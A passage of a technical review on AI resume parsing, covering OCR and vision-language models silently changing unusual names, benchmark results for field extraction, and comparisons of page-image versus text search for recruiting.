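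*Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (Zhang, 2026) compared nine specialised recognisers on real photographs of single words. All nine scored 10 to 18 points lower on rare words with rare letter sequences than on words of medium rarity. One read "Boerien" as "Experience". Zhang mainly blames the part of the recogniser that predicts each letter from the previous ones. But CRNN, an older system without that part, had the largest drop, so some rare words must be hard for other reasons.

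### Why the measured rates vary so much

Results are much worse on CHAOS-Bench, a test introduced in *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), than on FaithC4. CHAOS-Bench contains pages of academic papers with altered characters in some words, and it measures the share of altered words that a model transcribes exactly. The best of the compared models scored 14%.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, found that Qwen3.5-2B kept just 4% of the altered words on CHAOS-Bench. In FaithC4, the slightly larger Qwen3.5-4B got 97% of scrambled words right, and scrambling reduced the 2B model's accuracy even less than the 4B model's. The choice of model can't explain such a large gap, so the pages and the alterations must matter a great deal. None of these percentages is therefore a good estimate of how often a model would rewrite a name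 on a resume.

### Evidence from real scans

FaithC4's pages are clean and computer-generated. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 system configurations on 175 real microfilm scans from Uruguay's military dictatorship, mostly typewritten and often badly degraded. It used both word error rate and its character-level equivalent, character error rate (CER).

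Vision-language models were much more accurate than traditional OCR on a typical page. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had a median word error rate of 5%, against 22% for the best traditional system. But it did very badly on a few pages, so although its median character error rate was 1.7%, its mean was 11.2%, slightly worse than docTR's 10.2%. Some models left out large parts of a page. Others repeated text endlessly, often at long rows of dots, which some older resumes use between a job title and its dates.

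Errors in names are the most relevant to resumes. Gardella and colleagues found that vision-language models added people to lists of names, even where the text was clear. The models also replaced some people and countries with others, mostly in legible text. When a model accepted free-form instructions, the researchers had told it to keep the original spelling, invent nothing and mark unreadable text. The paper gives examples rather than counts, so it doesn't show how often these errors happen.

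Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared five vision-language models with two traditional systems on scanned editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. Here the training of the traditional system mattered more than its type. These are the median character error rates:

| System | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Kraken, traditional, trained on similar editions | 4.1% | 3.1% |
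| Best vision-language model for each language | 4.1% | 10.5% |
| Tesseract, traditional, not trained on similar editions | 7.5% | 24.6% |

Only the vision-language models got stuck in repetition, added formatting code or put Latin letters into Arabic lines.

In a second test, Karamolegkou and colleagues altered characters in Greek and Arabic text and rendered it as clean images. Character error rates rose by 11 to 42 points for the vision-language models and by 3 to 6 points for the traditional systems. This agrees with FaithC4, but the test did not use real scans.

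The study also measured how much the models' word substitutions in Greek depended on the image. Fluent substitutions depended on it less than ordinary letter confusions did for olmOCR-2-7B, but more for Qwen3-VL-8B. A fluent mistake therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't use the image.

### From altered words to unusual names

None of these experiments used resumes, so applying their results to Mira Carpentier is an inference. Her surname and her employer's name are each one or two letters away from a more familiar word, like many of the misspellings that models corrected. But "Carpentier" may have appeared in a model's training data, and its position at the top of a resume strongly suggests that it's a name. "Quantim" may be more likely to be misread, because the firm probably wasn't in the training data and "Quantum Foods" sounds like a real company.

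No published experiment appears to have counted how often current models change clearly printed, unusual surnames on modern documents. The closest evidence is indirect:

- Liang and colleagues give one example in which DeepSeek-OCR changed "Lin Mian" to "Lin Man" in a generated story.
- *CHURRO* (2025), a study of historical texts, reports that confusions such as "o" for "ø" frequently occur in proper names. A similar error would turn Sørensen into Sorensen.
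- In *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted first and last names from historical documents about as well from OCR text as from correct text. But the study reports fuzzy matches, which tolerate small differences, so "Carpenter" might count as correct.

If models do rewrite unusual names, this would affect applicants whose names are rare in the training data, and could cause more errors for some ethnic groups than others. None of these studies tested for such a difference.

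There is even less evidence on email addresses. The altered words in FaithC4 contain only letters. The closest test is a separate one by Lee and colleagues on 150 real PDFs containing ten-character product codes, which are as hard to predict as the most unusual email addresses. Qwen3-VL-4B, working from the page images, had an F1 score of 35%, compared with 96% when docTR transcribed the pages and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the codes.

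That comparison favours OCR too much because it pairs OCR with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable than the small models that worked from images. Even so, one of those models, Qwen3.5-4B, reached 94% on its own, compared with 86% for Tesseract with Claude. "m.carpentier" is also easier to guess than a random code because the name appears elsewhere on the page. However, a model that has already written "Carpenter" may change the address to match.

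### Detecting and reducing silent rewriting

If a resume has a reliable text layer, software can copy the name and email address directly from it, which avoids misreading them. Scans and photographs need some other check.

Looking for strange words won't catch every misreading. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a small model that marks likely OCR errors from the text alone. If "Carpentier" were misread, such a tool could flag "Carpent1er", but nothing in the text would mark "Carpenter" as an error. It might also flag "Quantim" when that is the correct spelling.

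Confidence scores can also mislead. One recogniser that Zhang tested had an average confidence of 0.93 in its wrong answers on rare words with rare letter sequences, compared with 0.89 on words of medium rarity. An employer who had a human check only the low-confidence names would miss many of these errors.

Comparing two systems is more promising. When Gardella and colleagues gave several vision-language models the same unreadable patch, the models invented different words, so a comparison would have exposed the problem. Two such models could still make the same correction to a misspelling. Pairing a vision-language model with traditional OCR is probably better, since Tesseract and docTR restored no scrambled words in FaithC4. If one system returns "Carpenter" and the other "Carpent1er", a person can look at the scan. A mismatch between an applicant's surname and email address is another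 warning sign that is easy to check, though many people's addresses don't contain their surname.

When Lee and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-4B not to correct anything, the extra errors from scrambling fell from 2.04 to 1.07 points. (The same model had lost 3.31 points in the main experiment, so results vary between runs.) But the instruction also raised the model's error rate on normal pages from 0.29% to 0.66%. Most resumes contain few oddities, so applying the instruction to the whole page could do more harm than good. Using it only for names and contact details might make more sense.

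The effect of other fixes depends heavily on the model and language. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried a method that gives the image more influence over each word. It lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's error by about 1 point in Greek but raised it by nearly 8 points in Arabic.

Training has produced larger gains. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on a mix of ordinary and altered pages and rewarded it for keeping the altered words. The share of altered words it kept on CHAOS-Bench rose from 4% to 60%, and its general document-reading score also improved. Alternatively, the model can give a line number and software can copy the text from that line, but this can't correct a word that was already wrong in the transcript.

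Employers could test their own system on scans of resumes with known contents, using a stricter measure than word error rate. *Render Before Reading* (2026) separately scores strings that contain a digit, an @ sign or a web address, and counts each as correct only if every character matches. If names and employers were scored the same way, misreading "Carpentier" as "Carpenter" would count as a failure even if the system read the rest of the resume perfectly.

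## Tests of parsing on resumes

Resumes are private, so researchers can rarely test parsers on real ones. Alibaba gave Zhu and colleagues resumes from its hiring system, and they compared a commercial parser, a general-purpose language model and their own system on the same files.

### How Alibaba's system works

The system first converts every file to PDF. After it combines the text layer with OCR, each piece of text has coordinates on the page, but the pieces don't yet have an order.

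A layout model then divides the page into blocks. Zhu and colleagues trained it on about 500 resumes where annotators had drawn boxes around the main regions, such as a sidebar. The text in a box only had to make sense when read left to right and top to bottom, so Zoë Brandt's resume would need one box for each column. Software sorts the boxes by their top-left corners, sorts the text inside each box, and numbers the lines.

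Next, the system sends the whole numbered text to a language model in three simultaneous requests, for personal details, work experience and education. The model writes out short answers such as the employer's name, but for a job description it returns only line numbers. Suppose part of Brandt's resume looks like this:

- 14: Payroll Manager, Harlow Foods
- 15: March 2021 – present
- 16: Ran monthly pay for 900 staff
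- 17: Replaced paper timesheets with an online form
- 18: Payroll Officer, Dunmore Logistics

The model returns the job title, the employer, the dates and lines 16–17 as the location of the job description. Ordinary software then copies those two lines from the source, so the model can't paraphrase them. Generating two numbers also takes much less time than generating a paragraph.

The model can still select the wrong text to copy. If it returned 16–18, Brandt's description would end with the title of her previous job. The model also still writes out names, email addresses and employers, so it could silently change the fields where changes would do the most harm.

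Finally, software standardises the dates, removes duplicates and checks each record against the resume. If it can't find the employer or job title in the resume's text, it discards the record. This removes jobs that the model invented, but it might remove real ones too. If the model changed Mira Carpentier's "Quantim Foods" to "Quantum Foods", a strict check would discard the whole record. The check would also miss a date that the model had copied correctly but assigned to the wrong employer.

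### Results on 100 real resumes

The real test resumes mixed Chinese and English, and many had unusual fonts or complicated layouts. Zhu and colleagues tried Claude 4 both on plain OCR text and as the language model inside their system. They also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 15,500 other resumes.

| System | Precision | Recall | Reported F1 | Recalculated F1 | Seconds per resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
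| Bello, a commercial parser | 0.836 | 0.746 | 0.817 | 0.79 | 1.6 |
| Claude 4 on plain OCR text | 0.896 | 0.901 | 0.919 | 0.90 | 22.7 |
| Claude 4 inside the system | 0.937 | 0.952 | 0.959 | 0.94 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B inside the system, untrained | 0.632 | 0.622 | 0.641 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B inside the system, trained | 0.938 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.95 | 1.5 |

The reported F1 scores must be too high. F1 always lies between precision and recall, yet Claude 4 on plain text has an F1 of 0.919 with a precision of 0.896 and a recall of 0.901. Averaging over fields can't explain this, because the average of the fields' F1 scores can't exceed the F1 calculated from their average precision and recall. The recalculated column gives that upper limit, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

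Claude 4 inside Zhu and colleagues' system scored 4 points higher than plain Claude 4 on their figures, or about 5 points higher after recalculation, though they describe the gain as 40 points. Plain Claude 4 beat the commercial parser by more, 10 or 11 points, mostly because of better recall. On these resumes, switching to a language model mattered more than the work on layout.

The system made Claude 4 about five times as fast, because it runs the three requests at the same time and line numbers are short. With the small trained model, the live system handles 240 to 300 resumes a minute, so 10,000 applications would take 33 to 42 minutes.

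### Most of the system's gain is in job descriptions

The overall scores hide a large difference between short facts and long text. These are the reported F1 scores by type of field on the real resumes:

| System | Dates | Employers, job titles, schools and degrees | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bello | 0.879 | 0.769 | 0.500 |
| Claude 4 on plain OCR text | 0.986 | 0.959 | 0.548 |
| Claude 4 inside the system | 0.972 | 0.949 | 0.854 |
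| Qwen3-0.6B inside the system, trained | 0.984 | 0.937 | 0.846 |

Claude 4 was slightly better at dates and names when it worked from plain OCR text. An employer that only filters by job title and years of experience would therefore gain speed from the full system, but probably not accuracy. The descriptions matter more if another model will compare each job with the vacancy.

A description counted as correct only if it was more than 90% similar to the answer, measured by edit distance. A 500-character description that lost one 60-character line would fail, so Claude 4's score of 0.548 doesn't mean that it lost half of the text.

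To find out which parts of the system helped, Zhu and colleagues removed them one at a time. They did this only on synthetic resumes, and measured the share of correct answers among the fields that the software could pair with an answer in the key:

| Version | All fields | Dates | Employers, job titles, schools and degrees | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.2% | 89.7% | 95.2% | 85.8% |
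| OCR for everything, text layer ignored | 90.7% | 89.2% | 94.5% | 74.3% |
| No layout model | 91.6% | 89.2% | 95.0% | 75.8% |
| Model writes out the descriptions | 92.1% | 89.7% | 95.2% | 78.1% |

Ignoring the text layer lowered scores by 11.5 points on descriptions but by less than one point on dates and names. This is fairly direct evidence that employers should keep using the text layer when a resume has one. A better OCR engine might narrow the gap, but it would be recovering characters that the file already contains.

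The layout model may help more than the table shows. If scrambled columns made the system miss a whole job, that job's fields had nothing to be paired with and were left out of the score. Zhu and colleagues also put the longest resumes in the training set, so they tested on the 494 shortest of 2,994. Longer resumes probably give a parser more chances to mix up sections.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

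Zhu and colleagues give weak evidence for their claim that their small model surpasses Claude 4. Its lead is half a point on 100 resumes. On the synthetic resumes, the small model came last, with an F1 of 0.917 against 0.927 for plain Claude 4 and 0.946 for Claude 4 inside the system. The paper also gives two sets of results for the small model on real resumes, and in the lower set it trails Claude 4 inside the system on dates, names and descriptions. It is fairer to conclude that the small model was about as accurate as Claude 4 and three times as fast.

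The small model was also trained on 13,000 resumes from the same source as the 100 test resumes. This makes the test reasonable for Alibaba, which will keep receiving similar applications. An employer in another country probably wouldn't get the same accuracy without training the model on its own resumes.

I think the answer key is a bigger problem.

The answer key started as the output of the system itself, running a model called Qwen-max, and human annotators then corrected it. People who check a plausible answer often leave it alone, so the key may have kept the system's start and end points for each description. That would favour the system on the fields where it gained most. The annotators presumably did change a fair amount, since the system running Qwen-max later scored only 0.937 against the finished key.

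The scoring was lenient in places. A partial employer name or job title could count as a match. The software ignored punctuation in email addresses, so "mcarpentier@example.com" would count as correct for "m.carpentier@example.com", although a message sent to it might not be delivered.

The test supports replacing older extraction software with a language model, but it can't show whether a vision-language model could also replace OCR, because no version gave a model the page image. Plain Claude 4 worked from OCR text, without the text layer that the full system used, so cleaner input may explain some of the full system's advantage.

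### Valid output and correct output

Software can store a model's answer only if the answer follows a set format, usually JSON, in which each value has a label such as "job_title". *Beyond Human Labels* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 language models on producing such answers from resumes. Newer models have since overtaken all 24. The paper's benchmark, ResumeBench, has 2,500 synthetic resumes in English, Chinese, German, French and Spanish. GPT-4o wrote the contents, and software placed them in 50 templates.

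With a setting that enforces JSON, GPT-4o gave valid output for 99.1% of resumes and Qwen-2.5-72B for 99.7%. But they scored only 0.60 and 0.62 on section matching, which measures the share of expected labels found in the output. The labels form a tree, with sections such as work experience at the top and fields such as job title below, and the score averages the share found at each level.

Suppose the format has four labels at the top level, ten at the second and three at the third. A model returns all four top labels and five of the ten below. At the third level it puts three job duties in one list, although the format has a separate label for each. Its score is:

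(4/4 + 5/10 + 0/3) / 3 = 0.5

Output with the wrong field names gets half marks, even if it is valid JSON and contains every fact on the resume. The wrong names can matter in practice because a database that looks for "job_title" will find nothing if the model wrote "position".

Much of the trouble seems to have come from ResumeBench's format, which had a separate numbered label for each job duty. Ling and colleagues also tried a simpler format, covering only contact details, work and education, on a smaller set of resumes. With this format, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.88 on the synthetic resumes, compared with 0.60 in the main test. In another experiment, giving Qwen-2.5-32B three solved examples from the same template raised its section matching from about 0.50 to 0.92, but only 84% of its outputs were valid, compared with at least 96% without examples.

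The smaller set also had 211 real resumes, and the models did worse on them than on the synthetic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B's section matching score fell from 0.88 to 0.79, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.87 to 0.73. Synthetic resumes are evidently easier, so a vendor's results on them are likely to overestimate performance on real ones.

A resume can be hard to parse even if it avoids columns, as Roche advises applicants to do. Across all the models, 88% of outputs were valid for an average template and 76% for the worst. The worst template had a single column, with many sections and jobs nested inside other entries. The second worst had two columns.

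Newer models have had trouble producing valid output. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on seven synthetic resumes in PDF format. Only 26 of the 42 outputs were valid, and 18.4% of fields passed.

The models read the resumes better than that figure suggests. An invalid output scored zero on all 31 fields, and among the valid outputs about 30% of fields passed. Each field also got a single pass or fail per resume, even if it held a long list. Ferguson and colleagues observe that on sports results this kind of scoring penalised differences in structure even when most individual values were right. The same probably happened with lists of jobs.

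Simple software could fix many of the invalid outputs, because a stray comma caused 31 of the 103 failures across all the document types in the test. The providers' own setting for enforcing a format did not work for resumes, because all three rejected the resume format as too complex or unsupported.

Retrying can also fix invalid output. *JobHop v2* (Johary, Bied and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract careers from about 400,000 real resumes held by the Flemish public employment service. The first attempt gave invalid output for 12.6% of them, and retrying with a higher output limit fixed them all. Invalid output therefore mostly adds cost and delay, and an employer will notice it, unlike a wrong date in a valid record.

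### When the answer key is uncertain

A parser may lose points because the resume is ambiguous. For example, annotators may disagree about whether an internship listed under education counts as a job.

Johary and colleagues estimated the effect of such disagreements on 200 of the Flemish resumes. They used three answer keys: one written by human annotators, one in which Claude Sonnet edited the human answers, and one that Claude Sonnet wrote independently. The best parser, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, scored 83.9 against the human key. The human key's average agreement with the other two was 86.6, so by that standard the model was 2.7 points below what one could reasonably expect.

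Claude Sonnet worked on two of the three keys, so the 86.6 doesn't measure only human disagreement. A score of 83.9 also doesn't mean that 83.9% of the fields were right, because a date with the right year and month earns 85 points rather than 100, and a completely wrong one still earns 15. The results for whole entries are easier to interpret. The model found 96.4% of the jobs and courses in the human key, and 93.9% of the entries it returned matched one in that key.

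These results leave out the resumes that were hardest to read. The employment service converted every file to plain text and masked personal details. Johary and colleagues then dropped about 40,000 of the roughly 440,000 resumes because they had little or no text left. Masking may have emptied some of these, but others were probably scans or badly encoded files, which need OCR.

### Tests on page images

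ResumeBench's main test used text that software had copied from the PDFs, so it involved no OCR. In a side experiment, Ling and colleagues gave vision-language models the page images of half the resumes. The results are shown below with those of text-only models of the same size, also tested on half the resumes. Text similarity measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the wording appears in the right order.

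| Model and input | Valid output | Section matching | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, text | 92.0% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, image | 98.5% | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, text | 96.0% | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-32B, image | 97.6% | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, text | 95.2% | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, image | 99.2% | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Ling and colleagues conclude that the models did noticeably better with images. Valid output improved at every size, but the other two measures both rose only for the largest model, and only slightly. The vision-language models had also received extra training, so the images may not be the reason for the improvement. Overall, though, the models did at least as well with images as with text from a simple PDF reader. This agrees with the SAP study's finding that the better models can read business documents about as well from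 images as from OCR text.

The images were clean renderings of computer-generated files, and scans would be harder to read. Zahour, Sebbar and colleagues (2026) used images of real resumes in *Intelligent Automated System for Parsing and Ranking Resumes*. Their system turns every file into an image, even a Word document that already contains usable text, and reads it with Tesseract. They report an average precision of 95% for finding the skills, experience and education sections on the page, but they didn't score the text that Tesseract produced. They also excluded resumes that lacked any of the sections they needed.

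No published test appears to measure how accurately current models extract each field from scanned or photographed resumes. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from Ferguson and colleagues' of the same name, includes scans and handwriting, but its eight business areas, such as finance and healthcare payments, don't include hiring. For now, an employer with many scanned resumes has to rely on results for other documents or run its own test.

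### How field errors add up

If a parser got each of 15 fields right 96% of the time and the errors were independent, about 54% of resumes would have no errors (0.96^15 ≈ 0.54).

Real errors aren't independent. If a few badly scrambled resumes account for most of the mistakes, more of the others will be perfect. But if one type of field is much harder than the rest, as dates were on the bank checks, fewer resumes will be perfect than one would expect from the average.

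Fifteen fields is also a low estimate for many applicants. The median career in Johary and colleagues' data has five jobs. The job titles, employers, start dates and end dates alone would make 20 fields, and the chance of getting them all right would be 44%.

Some of these errors, such as a missing word in a description, would do no harm, but a missing skill could keep an applicant out of the search results. *JobMatchAI* (2026) describes a job-matching system whose parser uses rules and patterns. On 45 labelled resumes, 94% of the skills it extracted were correct, but it found only 12% of the skills present. A recruiter who looked only at the extracted skills would see few mistakes, yet the low recall was the main limit on the quality of the system's searches.

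### Whether errors fall unevenly on applicants

A parser that doesn't judge applicants can still make more mistakes with some people's resumes than with others'. Ling and colleagues argue that parsing avoids the bias problems of hiring algorithms because it only extracts neutral facts, such as a degree or an employer, but this doesn't rule out unequal error rates.

Their own results differ somewhat between languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave valid output for 90% of English resumes and 74% of Spanish ones. All of its percentages are multiples of two, which suggests that they ran it on only 50 resumes per language. If so, the gap is 45 resumes against 37. GPT-4o gave valid output for at least 96% of resumes in every language. Its text similarity was lower in Chinese than in English (0.67 against 0.72), but higher in Chinese when they switched on the JSON setting.

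GPT-4o had more consistent trouble with the structure of Chinese resumes. Its output needed about 82 changes on average to correct the structure in Chinese and 60 in English, and the JSON setting made little difference. The resumes were synthetic, and the language of a resume is only a rough guide to an applicant's background. An employer would also need to know whether such errors changed who got an interview.

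The other tests offer less evidence on this. Zhu and colleagues report results by type of field rather than by group of applicants. The names on the Flemish resumes were masked, so that test can't show whether a parser misreads some groups' names more often.

Even if a parser were equally accurate on every field for everyone, some applicants could have more errors in their records than others. At 96% accuracy and four fields per job, an applicant with two jobs has a 28% chance of at least one error in their work history, while an applicant with eight jobs has a 73% chance. People who have moved between short contracts would therefore have more errors than people who stayed with one employer, and each wrong or missing date could change the years of experience the software calculates.

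## Experiments on searching page images instead of extracted text

A recruiter who searches extracted fields can find an applicant only if the parser got those fields right. Searching embeddings of the page images doesn't depend on the parser.

### How ColPali scores a page

The slow part of embedding search is computing embeddings for every page, which the model does before anyone searches. When a query arrives, the system only has to embed it and compare the result with the stored page embeddings. The simplest systems store one embedding per page, which has to represent everything on that page.

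*ColPali* (2024) introduced a model that stores about a thousand embeddings per page. It divides the page image into a grid of 32 by 32 patches and produces a list of 128 numbers for each patch. The query gets one embedding for each word or part of a word. The page's score is:

score = sum, over the query's words, of the highest similarity between that word and any patch on the page

Similarity here is the dot product, which multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. Suppose a recruiter searches for "payroll SQL", and Zoë Brandt's resume has only three patches:

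| Query word | "Payroll Manager" | "SQL, CPP" | Blank margin | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| payroll | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| SQL | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Her score is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. An applicant who has worked in payroll but lists no database skills might get 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 and rank below her. Brandt's two columns don't lower the score, because the best match counts wherever it is on the page.

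However, the sum doesn't reflect whether the matches belong together. A search for "manager Harlow Foods" could give a high score to someone who was a clerk at Harlow Foods and a manager somewhere else. ColPali's language model reduces this problem somewhat by processing all the patches together, so that each embedding reflects some of the surrounding page. *Beyond Bag-of-Patches* (2026) argues that relevance often depends on how the elements of a page are arranged, and trains a model to represent the whole layout as well.

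Small print is another weakness. ColPali shrinks each page to 448 by 448 pixels, according to *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (2025). At that size, 10-point type on an A4 resume would be about five pixels tall, which leaves very little detail to distinguish a 3 from an 8. Many newer models accept larger images.

### Results on ViDoRe

Researchers usually measure search with nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. It gives credit for each relevant result and reduces the credit further down the list:

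DCG = sum of (relevance of the result at position i) / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible order

If only one page is relevant, nDCG@5 is 1 when that page ranks first, 0.63 when it ranks second, 0.5 when it ranks third and 0.39 when it ranks fifth. Results after the fifth don't count. Papers often multiply the score by 100, but a score of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of searches succeeded.

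ColPali's developers also built a benchmark, ViDoRe, with ten sets of pages and queries. Five came from existing question-answering tests, mostly on scans, infographics, scientific figures and tables. The other five each had 1,000 pages of documents on one topic, such as energy or healthcare, and 100 queries that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote and people filtered. The developers compared ColPali with search over text from a standard extraction program, which also ran OCR on tables and images. These are the nDCG@5 scores, with averages for each half calculated from the published results:

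| Pages | ColPali | Text, keyword search | Text, embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five question-answering sets | 73.0 | 48.1 | 47.7 |
| Five topic sets | 89.5 | 82.8 | 84.6 |
| All ten | 81.3 | 65.5 | 66.1 |

ColPali's overall lead of about 15 points came mostly from the question-answering sets. On the topic sets, which look more like ordinary office documents, it led embedding search by only 5 points. On the environmental reports, which had the densest text, the two tied at 73.2.

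Text search was also at a disadvantage because the baseline used Tesseract, which *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) points out was no longer among the best OCR programs. On another benchmark, *Retrieval or Representation?* (2026) changed only the OCR, which raised accuracy by more than ten points. Text search with the better OCR still did worse than image search on questions about charts and other graphics.

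ColPali's training data included other examples from some of the question-answering datasets used to test it. This explains little of its lead, because a version trained on a separate dataset scored only 2.2 points lower.

*ViDoRe Benchmark V2* (Macé, Loison and Faysse, 2025) reported that the best models by then scored above 90 on the original ViDoRe. The third version is much harder. *ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026) tested search over 26,000 pages with 3,099 queries that people had checked. The best image search scored 59.8 on nDCG@10, the best text search 51.0, and ColPali 43.1. Jina-v4, a model that accepts both kinds of input, scored 57.6 with images and 50.4 with text.

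Text search scored higher than image search once Loison and colleagues added a reranker, a second model that compares the query with each of the top results and reorders them. A text reranker raised Jina-v4's text score from 50.4 to 63.6, while an image reranker raised its image score only from 57.6 to 57.8. An employer that can add a reranker may therefore get better results from text.

The best image model also did worse on keyword queries than on full questions in nearly every category. Recruiters often type keywords, so this could matter in practice.

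### The Duke study of scientific papers

*Document-as-Image Representations Fall Short for Scientific Retrieval* (Khalighinejad, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2026), from Duke University, reports a different result on 8,210 scientific papers totaling 144,653 pages. GPT-5.2 drafted the 547 queries, and people checked and edited them. Each query concerned a passage, table or figure in one paper, and the system had to find that paper. The benchmark, arXivDoc, includes the papers' LaTeX source, so the researchers had exact text without OCR. They also tried text extracted from the ordinary PDFs.

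| Input | Model | Passages | Tables | Figures | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX text | Qwen3-Embedding | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| PDF text | Qwen3-Embedding | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| LaTeX text with figures | Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Page images | Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| LaTeX text | ColQwen2.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Page images | ColQwen2.5 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

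These are nDCG@10 scores. The PDF text came from PyMuPDF, a free program. A second extraction program did almost as well, with 0.72 overall.

In Khalighinejad and colleagues' experiments, searching extracted text clearly worked better for queries about passages. But ColQwen2.5, a successor to ColPali, did better with page images on queries about figures and about equally well overall, so their conclusion that page images are consistently worse is too strong. They also report that the confidence intervals for text and images don't overlap, but that comparison appears to use an older image model that scored 0.67 rather than the best one, which scored 0.71.

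Their test may understate how well text works for simple searches, such as a recruiter's search for "CPP". They removed roughly 40% of the draft queries because keyword search had already put the right paper in its top five.

Text was also much cheaper to store. The best text index took up 2.6 GB, against 47.5 GB for ColQwen2.5's page images.

When the team ran the same comparison on four ViDoRe collections, images generally won. Qwen3-VL-Embedding scored between 0.51 and 0.68 with images, and Qwen3-Embedding between 0.50 and 0.64 with OCR text. Khalighinejad and colleagues suggest two reasons:

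- **Density of text.** The scientific papers average 947 tokens (words or parts of words) per page, compared with 108 to 704 in the ViDoRe collections, which rely more on charts and layout. In a separate experiment, the researchers put more and more text on a single page, and image search deteriorated faster than text search.
- **Vague queries.** ViDoRe's queries are shorter and less specific, so several pages may answer the same one. The researchers took 100 queries on which text search had failed and had GPT-5.2 check the results. For 22 of them, text search had found a page that did answer the query but that the benchmark counted as wrong.

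The density explanation fits ColPali's tie on the environmental reports. But it doesn't fit all four ViDoRe collections, since images led by 15 points on one with 582 tokens per page and by only 4 points on the one with 108. As for vague queries, the researchers didn't check image search's failures, which may include just as many correct answers.

Other tests on scientific papers also gave conflicting results. In *IRPAPERS* (2026), text search put the right page first for 46% of queries and image search for 43%. In *VisDocAgentBench* (2026), the best image search did so for 40% and the best simple text search for under 7%. The queries in that benchmark give only an indirect clue to the page, so a system may have to follow links between several pages. The type of query seems to matter at least as much as the type of document.

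### Which case resumes resemble

No published experiment appears to have tested page-image search on resumes. *Defining Page-Centric Visual Document Retrieval and Evaluating Existing Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zuo and Sun, 2026) reviewed 42 visual document retrieval benchmarks, and none of them seems to be a resume collection. Only one used queries from real searches. ViDoRe V3 has a human-resources set, on which Jina-v4 scored 59.5 when searching page images and 52.8 when searching text, but the benchmark consists of long public documents.

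Resumes have something in common with both sides. The facts recruiters search for are nearly always words, as in the Duke passages, and few resumes have charts. But *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* calls layout crucial for understanding resumes, even though they contain more text than documents such as receipts. A resume page with 450 words would have roughly 600 tokens, which is within ViDoRe's range and well below the Duke average.

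Text search probably works at least as well as image search for resumes with a sound text layer and a simple layout. Image search is more promising for scans and for designs that scramble the extracted text. An employer could check this by running its recruiters' past searches on both text and images.

Most benchmarks also test how well a system ranks pages, whereas recruiters want to rank applicants. Suppose Brandt's payroll jobs are on page one of her resume and her software skills are on page two. A system that scores each applicant by their best page would rank her below someone equally qualified who fit everything on one page.

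*DocPC* (You, Jiang et al., 2026) tested ranking of whole documents on 3,850 reports, textbooks and similar files. Without extra training, image search scored 34.6 and the best text search 34.0. Training the image model on similar documents raised its score to 38.9. Combining the first four pages of each document into one picture raised it to 44.1 and cut storage by a factor of ten. The text systems had no such training, so the final gap is weak evidence that images themselves work better than text. The paper also warns that small text can become illegible in the combined picture, which would be a serious drawback for resumes.

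### What an index without text leaves undone

A similarity score can't confirm that an applicant holds a required licence, because a similar certificate or an expired licence may score almost as high as the valid one. It also can't select people with five years' experience, because that requires subtracting one date from another.

The rest of the hiring system also needs fields. Payroll software needs a new employee's name and address, and a report on how many applicants had a certain qualification needs that qualification recorded as a countable value. An employer could save money by having a vision-language model extract these fields only for the shortlist, but it would then have no structured record of the other applicants.

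Applicants can correct a parsed profile if the employer shows it to them. Brandt would notice a missing job title or a wrong date. With ColPali, the employer would store about 131,000 numbers for each page of her resume, and neither she nor a recruiter could tell which were wrong.

It would also be hard to explain why she ranked low. ColPali can produce a useful heatmap of the patches that best matched each query word, but if no patch matched "SQL" well, the map wouldn't show whether she had left the skill out or the model had failed to read it. Text embeddings are no easier to interpret, but a recruiter can search the extracted text for "SQL".

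Asking a language model to point out the evidence afterwards isn't yet a reliable substitute. Loison and colleagues had two models draw boxes around the parts of a page that supported an answer. The better model scored 0.09 for overlap with boxes drawn by people, while different people's boxes scored 0.60 against each other.

Paired-resume tests have found bias in embedding search over resumes, and searching page images instead of extracted text wouldn't remove it. A page image can add information that text extraction leaves out, such as the applicant's photograph.

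### Keeping both text and images

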